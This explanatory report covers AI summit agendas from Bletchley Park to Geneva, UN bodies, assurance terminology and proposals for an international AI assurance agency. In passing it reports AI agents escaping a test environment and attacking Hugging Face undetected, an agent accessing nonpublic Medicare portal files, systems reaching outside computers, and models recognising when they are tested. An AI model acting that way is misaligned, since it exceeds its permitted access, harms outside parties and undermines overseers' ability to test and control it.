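# AI summit agendas and the idea of an international agency for AI assurance

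## AI summits, UN talks and what assurance means

Governments have met at a series of artificial intelligence (AI) summits since 2023, and in United Nations talks since July 2026, to work out which questions about AI need joint action. One question is how a country can trust someone else's safety assessment. Most developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, are based in the United States or China, but people nearly everywhere use the models. A government in Nairobi or Lisbon that wants to know whether such a model is safe enough for its hospitals can take the developer's word, test the model itself, or rely on another country's judgement.

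Even a well-equipped country finds it hard to test advanced AI models on its own. An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests such models or studies how to test them. The best-funded is Britain's AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023. It relies on developers to provide their models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A month later Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the leading models before release.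 Asked how durable this was, he replied that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how long any outcome will last, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Most governments have no AI safety institute or similar body. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions that do, including the European Union, while the UN has 193 member states. But a country can have a stake in a model's safety without adopting the model. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, had accessed nonpublic files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had reached no sensitive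 personal data. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, this happened during testing, before the system had reached any customers.

### The bodies and their powers

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. The declarations they sign there are political promises without legal force. The institutions that grew up around the summits may matter more. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, traces a network of safety institutes, an international scientific report on AI safety and a set of company safety commitments to Bletchley and Seoul. Since December 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation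 and Science (the Network). Its members work on how to test advanced models.

The United Nations added two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a platform for discussion. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet for up to two days a year, and two co-chairs write a summary. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The same UN resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot rule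 on whether a particular model may be sold.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, turn general principles into technical specifications. The ITU group that writes security standards went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year. But as Biometric Update explains, a standard can only specify how an agent proves its identity or what records it must leave. Governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what happens to those who fail.

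Almost none of these bodies can bind anyone. Binding rules come mainly from legislatures and apply only within their own territory or market. The main examples are the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier developers. The nearest international exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* contrasts with the "largely non-binding" UN resolution. But the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no model tests that a health ministry, for example, could use. Newer pledges have the same weakness as the summit declarations. In November 2026 France, Canada and a few other governments joined ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international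 declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the US nor the Chinese government signed, and that nobody has yet explained how the signatories would enforce it.

### From a test to a decision: the basic terms

People in this field use half a dozen words for checking, often loosely, but the differences matter once a foreign government has to act on the result. Suppose a company claims that its model gives an untrained person no meaningful help in breaking into a hospital's computer network. A health ministry in another country is considering using the model and wants to know whether the claim is true.

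An *evaluation* is a test that measures what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. A laboratory in the company's home country might set up fifty simulated hospital networks and let untrained volunteers attack them, some with the model's help and others with only a search engine. If the first group broke into four networks and the second into two, that measurement would hold only for those networks, those volunteers and that version of the model. It would not show whether the difference amounts to "meaningful help", and with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that current evaluation techniques also often fail to predict how a model performs in real use, either because the scores are inflated or because the test environment differs too much from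 real conditions.

*Assurance* is evidence and independent judgement that let someone who did not build a system rely on a stated claim about it. In the example, an assessor with no stake in the sale would read the laboratory's report, ask whether the volunteers had enough time and skill to get the most out of the model, and check that the version tested is the version being sold. The assessor would then give an opinion on the claim, such as that the evidence supports it only while the company's filters are switched on. That opinion would be more useful to the ministry than the figure "four out of fifty" alone.

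*Conformity assessment* is narrower. It checks that a product, process or organisation meets a written requirement, so someone must write the requirement first. If the law in the company's home country requires developers to run an intrusion test before release and publish the method, an assessor can confirm that the company did both. The company would pass even if its model did badly, because the law set no limit on the result. In practice, people use the terms inconsistently. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group with a blueprint for federal law, wants "independent assurance" to verify that developers comply with minimum standards, which is conformity assessment under the stricter definitions.

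*Accreditation* is formal confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, but does not vouch for any single report. Accreditation for AI assessors is underdeveloped. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, the work plan of a non-profit coalition, treats it as an open question how assurance providers can demonstrate their competence, independence and legitimacy. *Look to the Skies*, an essay on aviation as a model for AI governance, asks who evaluates the evaluators, and observes that firms now offering AI audits would like to work to a globally recognised benchmark, which does not yet exist. Without one, it is hard to say what standard an accreditor should use to assess these firms.

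*Verification* means checking that a state or company does what it has declared or promised. The company may have promised to keep its filters on for every foreign customer, and its government may have promised to test every model of this kind. An inspector checks whether they kept those promises, without judging whether the promises were good. The term comes up most often in dealings between rivals. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say its purpose is to increase confidence that other countries are upholding shared commitments.

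The ministry must then decide whether to rely on a foreign assessor's opinion. If the two governments had a *mutual recognition* agreement, each would accept the other's assessments without repeating them. A looser arrangement is *interoperable assessment*, where methods and reports differ between countries but officials can compare them and reuse parts. The ministry might then accept the laboratory's raw results and redo only the part that depends on its own language or hospitals. Neither arrangement is settled for frontier models, and Biometric Update lists the recognition of foreign evaluations among the questions that even a UN convention on AI would leave unresolved.

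It is unclear how much independent assurance takes place. *Look to the Skies* describes a fast-growing industry. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, a report on a workshop in Glasgow, Pratt calls demand for outside assurers low and blames unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what assurers offer and companies' fear of exposing proprietary systems. In a poll at the workshop, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. The poll is weak evidence about what buyers think, because the attendees worked on assurance and some of them sell it. The two accounts are compatible because an industry can grow quickly from a very small base.

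### Four things that can be assured

So far the claim has been about a model. The ministry could also ask about the system its hospitals would run, the company's practices, or the authority that supervises the company. Each of these needs its own claim and evidence.

| What is assured | A claim about it in the hospital example | Evidence that bears on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It gives an untrained person no meaningful help with a break-in | Evaluations, with the filters on and off |
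| The deployed system | The hospital's assistant cannot send patient records outside the hospital | Tests of the installation: accounts, tools, network access, logs |
| The developer's safety process | The company tests every new version and holds back any that fails | Its published safety framework, internal records, incident reports |
| The national regulator | The authority in the company's home country examines such models competently and free of pressure | Its legal powers, staff, access to models and past decisions |

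A good result for the model does not settle whether the hospital's installation is safe. In 2026 Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached outside parties' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. The same models would have reached nobody if the connection had been correctly closed. Biometric Update concludes that an autonomous system's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. It cites a proposal by the legal scholar Federico Fusco that ratings should cover the model as its users will run it and be reassessed after every update. A hospital that tightly restricts its assistant also learns nothing about what the same model does for a customer with fewer restrictions. Current practice leans towards assessing the model. Assurers told Pratt that most of their work comes before deployment and that clients request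 monitoring afterwards less than any other service.

Testing a model or an installation would have given Australia little useful information, because the agent that entered its Medicare portal was not yet a product. Australia needed to know about the developer's process, in this case how OpenAI ran its tests. This is a strong reason for assuring the process itself, and it fits ARI's demand that the US government also be able to see which frontier models developers are using internally. But a sound process does not guarantee a safe model. A company can follow its own safety framework exactly and still release something dangerous because the framework requires too little, so ARI wants minimum federal standards for what such frameworks contain.

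The regulator is the easiest of the four to overlook, but it may matter most to a foreign government, whose ministry will often know only that the authorities in the company's home country have looked at the model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes this as a framework for the government to test the models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days except to decide whether a model falls under it. The government's own testing centre has separate agreements with five developers, and they find it unclear whether the two arrangements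 will connect. A ministry that hears "the US government had the model for a month" therefore cannot conclude from the order that anybody tested it, though somebody may have. A regulator's competence does not guarantee a result either. Few doubt that the British institute knows how to test a model, but in September 2026 it still had nothing to report on Mythos 5.1.

### A family of proposals

No international agency for AI assurance exists as of December 2026, and the phrase refers to many different ideas. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, ranging from panels that build scientific consensus to bodies that enforce standards or distribute access to the technology. Only some of them would provide assurance in the sense defined here.

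*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the proposal with the most government support. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026 with the signatures of 22 leaders, and by November more than 30 countries backed it, according to *Look to the Skies*. The day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The 2026 call asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that trigger extra duties or consultations. A separate paragraph leaves independent evaluation for companies to arrange, so the institution could fulfil its role under the statement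 without testing any models.

Other proposals include a UN framework convention, suggested by Singapore, and a "global standards body", backed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. China has gone furthest towards founding an organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is quite different from independently judging a model's safety. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the Finnish and Norwegian statement is not binding and does not found a UN agency, name technical thresholds or create a mandatory testing regime, all of which governments would have to negotiate.

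## How a summit's agenda is set, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Governments have no standing forum for negotiating an international AI agency, so supporters need someone to put it on the agenda of a summit or a UN meeting. The AI summit series has no charter or permanent secretariat. Each host largely sets the agenda, and the next host can drop a subject that mattered to the previous one.

### How a subject gets into a declaration

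The host chooses the themes first. Britain wanted a meeting about the dangers of frontier models, and in 2023 its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to lead the preparatory talks. They had about three months to persuade leading AI nations and experts to take a shared approach, according to an announcement by Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site where the summit took place. France planned a broader summit for 2025. ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* mentions openness, governance, the workplace and culture among the intended subjects. India built its 2026 summit around seven pillars and set up a working group for each.

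Officials in the host government then write a draft, drawing on the working groups where these exist, and send it to other capitals. Negotiators argue over the wording, often until the summit itself, but do not vote on it. A government that dislikes a passage can ask the host to change it, and if the host refuses, the government can only decline to sign. Hosts usually want many signatories, including the big powers, so they have a reason to soften whatever a big power objects to.

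If a host proposed a sentence committing governments to recognise each other's safety test results, it would probably meet resistance from governments that reject outside judgement of their companies and from those with no institute of their own. Negotiators could weaken the sentence to "work towards comparable testing", or add the word "voluntary". They could also move it to a separate text that fewer governments sign, as Britain did at Bletchley Park. All the governments there signed a declaration that mentions testing in general terms. A smaller group, without China, joined several leading companies in endorsing a separate chair's statement on testing models before release.

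The host works out a list of voluntary commitments with companies, which do not sign the governments' declaration, and announces the list alongside it. This is quicker than negotiating with dozens of states and allows more specific promises. But the companies have a say in the wording, and governments that took no part in the drafting have little reason to check whether the companies keep their promises.

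After a summit, the next host decides what to continue and is not obliged to continue anything. Work is most likely to survive if an organisation has taken it on between summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an international network of AI safety institutes. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, as The Fiji Times reported in *US to convene global AI safety summit in November*. Britain met developers in the city the same week to discuss how to put their Seoul promises into practice. By then France was preparing a summit with quite different priorities, but the institutes had their own staff and could continue their work.

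The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, offers a recent example of a subject dropping out. In 2023 its members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a framework through which companies report on how they follow the code. Officials updated the framework around a meeting of digital ministers in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues point out that none of the texts the leaders adopted in Évian in June mentioned the process. The reporting can continue without a mention, though companies may take it less seriously if leaders appear to have lost interest.

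### The four summits compared

| Summit | Host | Main themes | Declaration | Signatories | Lasting product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | Risks from frontier models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | An international scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seoul Declaration, for leaders; a separate ministerial statement | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' text | The network of safety institutes; company commitments on safety frameworks |
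| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima process |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Seven pillars, mostly about access and development | Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations at adoption, later 91, including the US and China | Company commitments on usage data and multilingual evaluation |

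The Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers when it was adopted, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. Later reports give 91. The simplest explanation is that three more endorsers joined after the summit. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, who attended the summit, applies the later figure to "countries and international organizations", so 91 is not the number of countries alone.

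The lists of signatories have grown since 2023 as the themes have widened. Vague wording probably makes a declaration easier to sign, but a host that invites more governments can also expect more signatures, even if the text stays the same. Bletchley was a closed event, while India admitted 300,000 people and set out to involve countries that had no part in the earlier talks.

### What the companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

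Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain at what point the company would consider a severe risk from its models intolerable, and how it would keep the risk below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

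This was the most useful promise of the series for a foreign government, which could in principle compare a company's behaviour with a written commitment. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. The companies also agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, but they could decide when an evaluation was appropriate.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published or updated a framework in the days around the Paris summit, but several other signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The commitments survived France's change of theme. In November 2026 the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed them among the groundwork for further cooperation.

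The companies made a different kind of promise in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can better understand its effects on jobs and skills, and to strengthen evaluations across languages and local contexts. Neither promise requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, but the second is relevant to assurance. A health ministry in East Africa that wants to use an assistant in Swahili learns little from a test run in English, and the safety frameworks promised in Seoul did not specifically address this problem.

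### Two refusals in Paris and a signature in New Delhi

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, took almost the opposite position in his speech to the summit, warning against excessive regulation and complaining of "hand-wringing about safety". The French hosts could hardly have won both signatures by editing the text, since stronger passages on security risks might have pleased Britain but put off the United States further.

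A year later the United States signed the summit declaration in New Delhi, though its policy had not obviously changed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. According to Brookings, the declaration's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks meant that Washington could sign without accepting an international rule or a new institution. The Brookings researchers take the signature as a sign that the Trump administration may be open to soft cooperation.

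The United States also wanted to sell its AI abroad. Kratsios promoted American chips and models as a way for independent countries to build "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under their own control, and the administration presented new programmes to finance these exports. A summit about spreading the technology suited that purpose much better than one about its dangers. Brookings does not give this as the reason for the signature, but it is compatible with the reason Brookings does give, and commercial interest may well have made a harmless text attractive as well as acceptable.

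Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, dismissed the declaration as another round of generic voluntary promises. She argued that American support showed the agenda had the industry's approval and would do little to protect the public. She and the Brookings researchers both think the wording was weak enough for Washington to accept, but they disagree about whether a weak text that the United States signs is worth more than a stronger one that it refuses.

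The American signature has some value for international assurance if officials use voluntary cooperation to compare test methods and results, since most of the leading developers are American. If nothing follows from the declaration, Kak is right. The declaration does little to settle the matter, because it gives governments no right to request foreign test results.

### Did safety leave the agenda?

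After New Delhi, many people who followed the series concluded that safety had left the agenda. A comparison of the declarations gives this view some support. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made clear who was supposed to do what. In it, governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety" of their systems, including through safety testing and evaluations. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and monitoring potentially harmful capabilities.

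In New Delhi governments agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most economic and social benefit from the technology. The passage describes safety as useful for adoption and does not assign anyone a task. Safety had been the reason for meeting in 2023, but in New Delhi safe and trusted AI was one of seven pillars and was handled by one working group. The other six pillars were human capital, inclusion, science, access to AI resources, resilience and efficiency, and economic growth and social good.

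Brookings describes the same change, from "safety" in Britain and South Korea to "action" in Paris and then to diffusion and development in New Delhi. But the researchers also found plenty of safety work at or around the Indian summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, presented its new edition there. The Trump administration had taken "safety" out of the US institute's name, but the institute still convened the international network. At an OECD session, participants discussed a second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework.

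Several conversations in New Delhi were about testing. Participants said that models now reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, so these no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. They found it easier to test whether a system reliably does things it is already known to do than to look for abilities nobody has thought of. Specialists would need to resolve these problems before two countries could compare results, and they kept working on them while the leaders moved on to other subjects in their text.

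So safety was no longer the headline topic, but technical experts continued to discuss it in working sessions. This is only partly reassuring, because experts can agree on how to run a test, but only governments can give an international body the right to demand access to a model. To do that, governments would first have to take up the question in their own negotiations.

The theme also changed for a better reason than industry pressure. Many governments fear that cost, regulation or systems that do not work in their languages will shut them out of AI, and they regard access as the more urgent problem. In their view, the 2023 agenda, which a few rich countries had largely chosen, neglected the people it was supposed to protect. A proposal for an assurance agency that does not address this concern will struggle to win their support, however good the agency's tests are.

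### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The same disagreement about priorities came up in preparations for the UN's Global Dialogue. Unlike a summit host, the two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, could not choose a theme themselves. The General Assembly had set the broad terms, and the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the staff, skills and equipment to develop, use and oversee AI. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society taken together, put safety first.

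The organisers included both. Participants met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for plenaries on opportunities, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. All 193 UN member states could take part. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The figure is probably impossible to verify, since almost any conference could count as a discussion, but it gives an idea of how few governments had a say in the earlier summits.

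At a closed meeting of policy specialists two weeks later, several participants told Tanner and colleagues that they were moderately encouraged by the result, and some regarded Geneva as the first real chance for countries of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others complained that the discussion had remained abstract. Including more participants does not by itself make an agenda more specific. The United States sent a working-level official, whose remarks stressed adoption and economic growth.

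### The incidents of summer 2026

Public concern grew sharply soon after the Dialogue. In July it emerged that OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. According to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, the agents worked together over several days and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later reported other hacking incidents. Together with the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, these cases gave governments a concrete reason to ask how developers supervise unreleased models.

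Safety was already returning to the agenda before the incidents. Most non-governmental groups had ranked it first in the UN consultations, and governments had given it a plenary of its own in Geneva. The incidents seem to have made politicians treat the subject more urgently. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. AI became a mass product in those nine years, so the incidents can explain only part of the rise. The Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control.

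### A second Paris text

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and developers together in Paris for a meeting outside the regular series. Heads of state or government from eight countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, took part, as did the US treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call, which has almost nothing in common with the statement issued in Paris in February 2025. Shared testing was now near the top of the agenda.

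Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They intend to build on the Network's work. The evaluations are to focus on malicious use, above all in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. A ministry without its own testing laboratory could then at least see what others had measured and how.

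The developers promised to report publicly on the known capabilities, limits and risks of their systems, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to maintain ways of shutting them down. These promises go further than the Seoul commitments, which left the use of outside evaluations largely to the companies' discretion. The governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. They said only that they would study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on incidents.

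The French AI safety group CeSIA nevertheless said that the call lacks a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In a video message two weeks later, Macron argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the call's principles. A large market such as the EU could probably enforce that condition, but a small country could do so only with others, since a developer might just leave.

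The call stayed open to new signatories, so the reported totals differ. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety, separate from the regular series, in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The hosts planned no negotiated outcome. Military uses were off the agenda, though Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. A roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity let the hosts address the concerns of developing countries as well as safety.

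Global Issues reported that a senior US diplomat and Chinese experts were expected to attend. More than 250 people took part, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. Gill gave a practical argument for holding such a meeting in a small state. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A model built in California can pose a risk to any of these countries, and most could do little about it.

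In a public conversation with Guterres, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Cutting off access would limit the damage from a mistaken safety assessment, but it would not help Barbados judge whether the assessment was right.

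The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, despite its title, mainly concerns capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of specialised AI chips. They urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

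The funding is uncertain. Guterres has proposed a global fund for capacity-building with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, but the closing text names no donors, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes. The newspaper describes the text as the hosts' own political appeal and found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. Hosts who do not negotiate a text can choose their own wording and avoid the softening that the Delhi Declaration went through, but without signatures they cannot claim that other governments have agreed to it.

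Guterres used the occasion to call for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards, with basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

In his opening speech he had asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, and said he was not assuming one model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This is close to interoperable assessment but stops short of mutual recognition. Gill added that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build up their own AI safety arrangements.

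Reports of the deadline differ slightly. The UN's news service, in an article that allAfrica carried, quotes Guterres asking member states to "begin discussions" on a framework. Xinhua and Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* report that he urged them to develop it within a year. The two requests are compatible, since governments would have to begin soon to finish by November 2027. Governments have accepted neither request so far. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and he said he would advise his successor to make the matter a priority, though his successor is free to decide otherwise.

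### The calendar up to Geneva

Three scheduled meetings fall within the year that Guterres gave governments. One is an informal plenary of the General Assembly on 15 December 2026. Member states exchange views at such meetings but do not adopt resolutions, so the plenary could at most show how much support the framework has.

The Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027 in New York, where governments will also hold a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. This second session may be the last, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more meeting, as participants reminded each other in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. The review could be a chance to extend the mandate. Without an extension, governments that want to keep discussing comparable tests at the UN will need a new arrangement just as the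 deadline for the framework approaches.

The fifth summit of the regular series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the federal communications office. The government's two priorities are to use AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and to encourage trustworthy, responsible and safe use. These priorities combine the themes of New Delhi and Bletchley Park, and they match the split between governments and other groups in the UN consultations.

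Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. From 2016 to 2025 she was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where governments pay for shared equipment and rely on shared results. Her tasks include bringing in high-level participants and advancing possible initiatives and outcomes, so she is well placed to influence what reaches the negotiators.

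The office says it deliberately left the priorities open enough to include new developments. In the months before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in Road to Geneva, a series of events and consultations. A government that wants shared safety testing in the final text could propose it there under the second priority, and would do best to secure other governments' support first.

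## Shared evidence: international scientific assessments of AI

Governments that negotiate about AI safety often have different evidence. A government with its own testing institute may have seen results that others have not, while one without an institute may know only what developers publish. Two international scientific efforts, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel, now try to narrow this gap. Both aim for a shared understanding of what experts know about AI, how firmly they know it and what they still dispute.

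Governments can agree on the evidence and still choose opposite policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Two governments could agree with this finding, and one might ban such models until tests rule out the danger while the other allows them as long as the safeguards stay in place. They would disagree about how much risk to accept, which a scientific report cannot settle.

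Scientists writing an assessment mostly judge how far existing studies support a conclusion, rather than testing models themselves. A health ministry could learn from the assessment that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It could then treat any single test result with more caution, but it would learn nothing about the particular version its hospitals want to buy.

### How the climate panel works

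In September 2024 a group of UN experts called for an AI science panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Its procedure is slow and elaborate because its reports have to be accurate and governments have to accept them as their own.

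Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments picks the teams. The authors work unpaid and assess published research instead of doing new studies. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

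The full volumes run to thousands of pages, so the authors write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates approve this summary line by line, by consensus, with authors in the room. Delegates can change the wording, but the summary must stay consistent with the full report, so the authors can resist a change that contradicts it. Governments accept the full report as a whole and do not edit it.

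When delegates must agree by consensus, they can delete a passage more easily than they can falsify it. In 2014 they could not agree on charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, so they dropped the charts from the summary on reducing emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, where far fewer people saw them.

The authors also use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probability:

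| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Extremely likely | at least 95% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, reflects how much good evidence there is and how well the studies agree. The fixed terms let readers follow a finding over decades. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 it no longer gave a probability and called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

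### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. After an interim version, the first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, according to the UK government. The second followed in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research groups. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

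Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

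The nominees give "technical feedback only". Unlike IPCC delegates, they cannot block a sentence they object to. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also comment on the draft. The writers then decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

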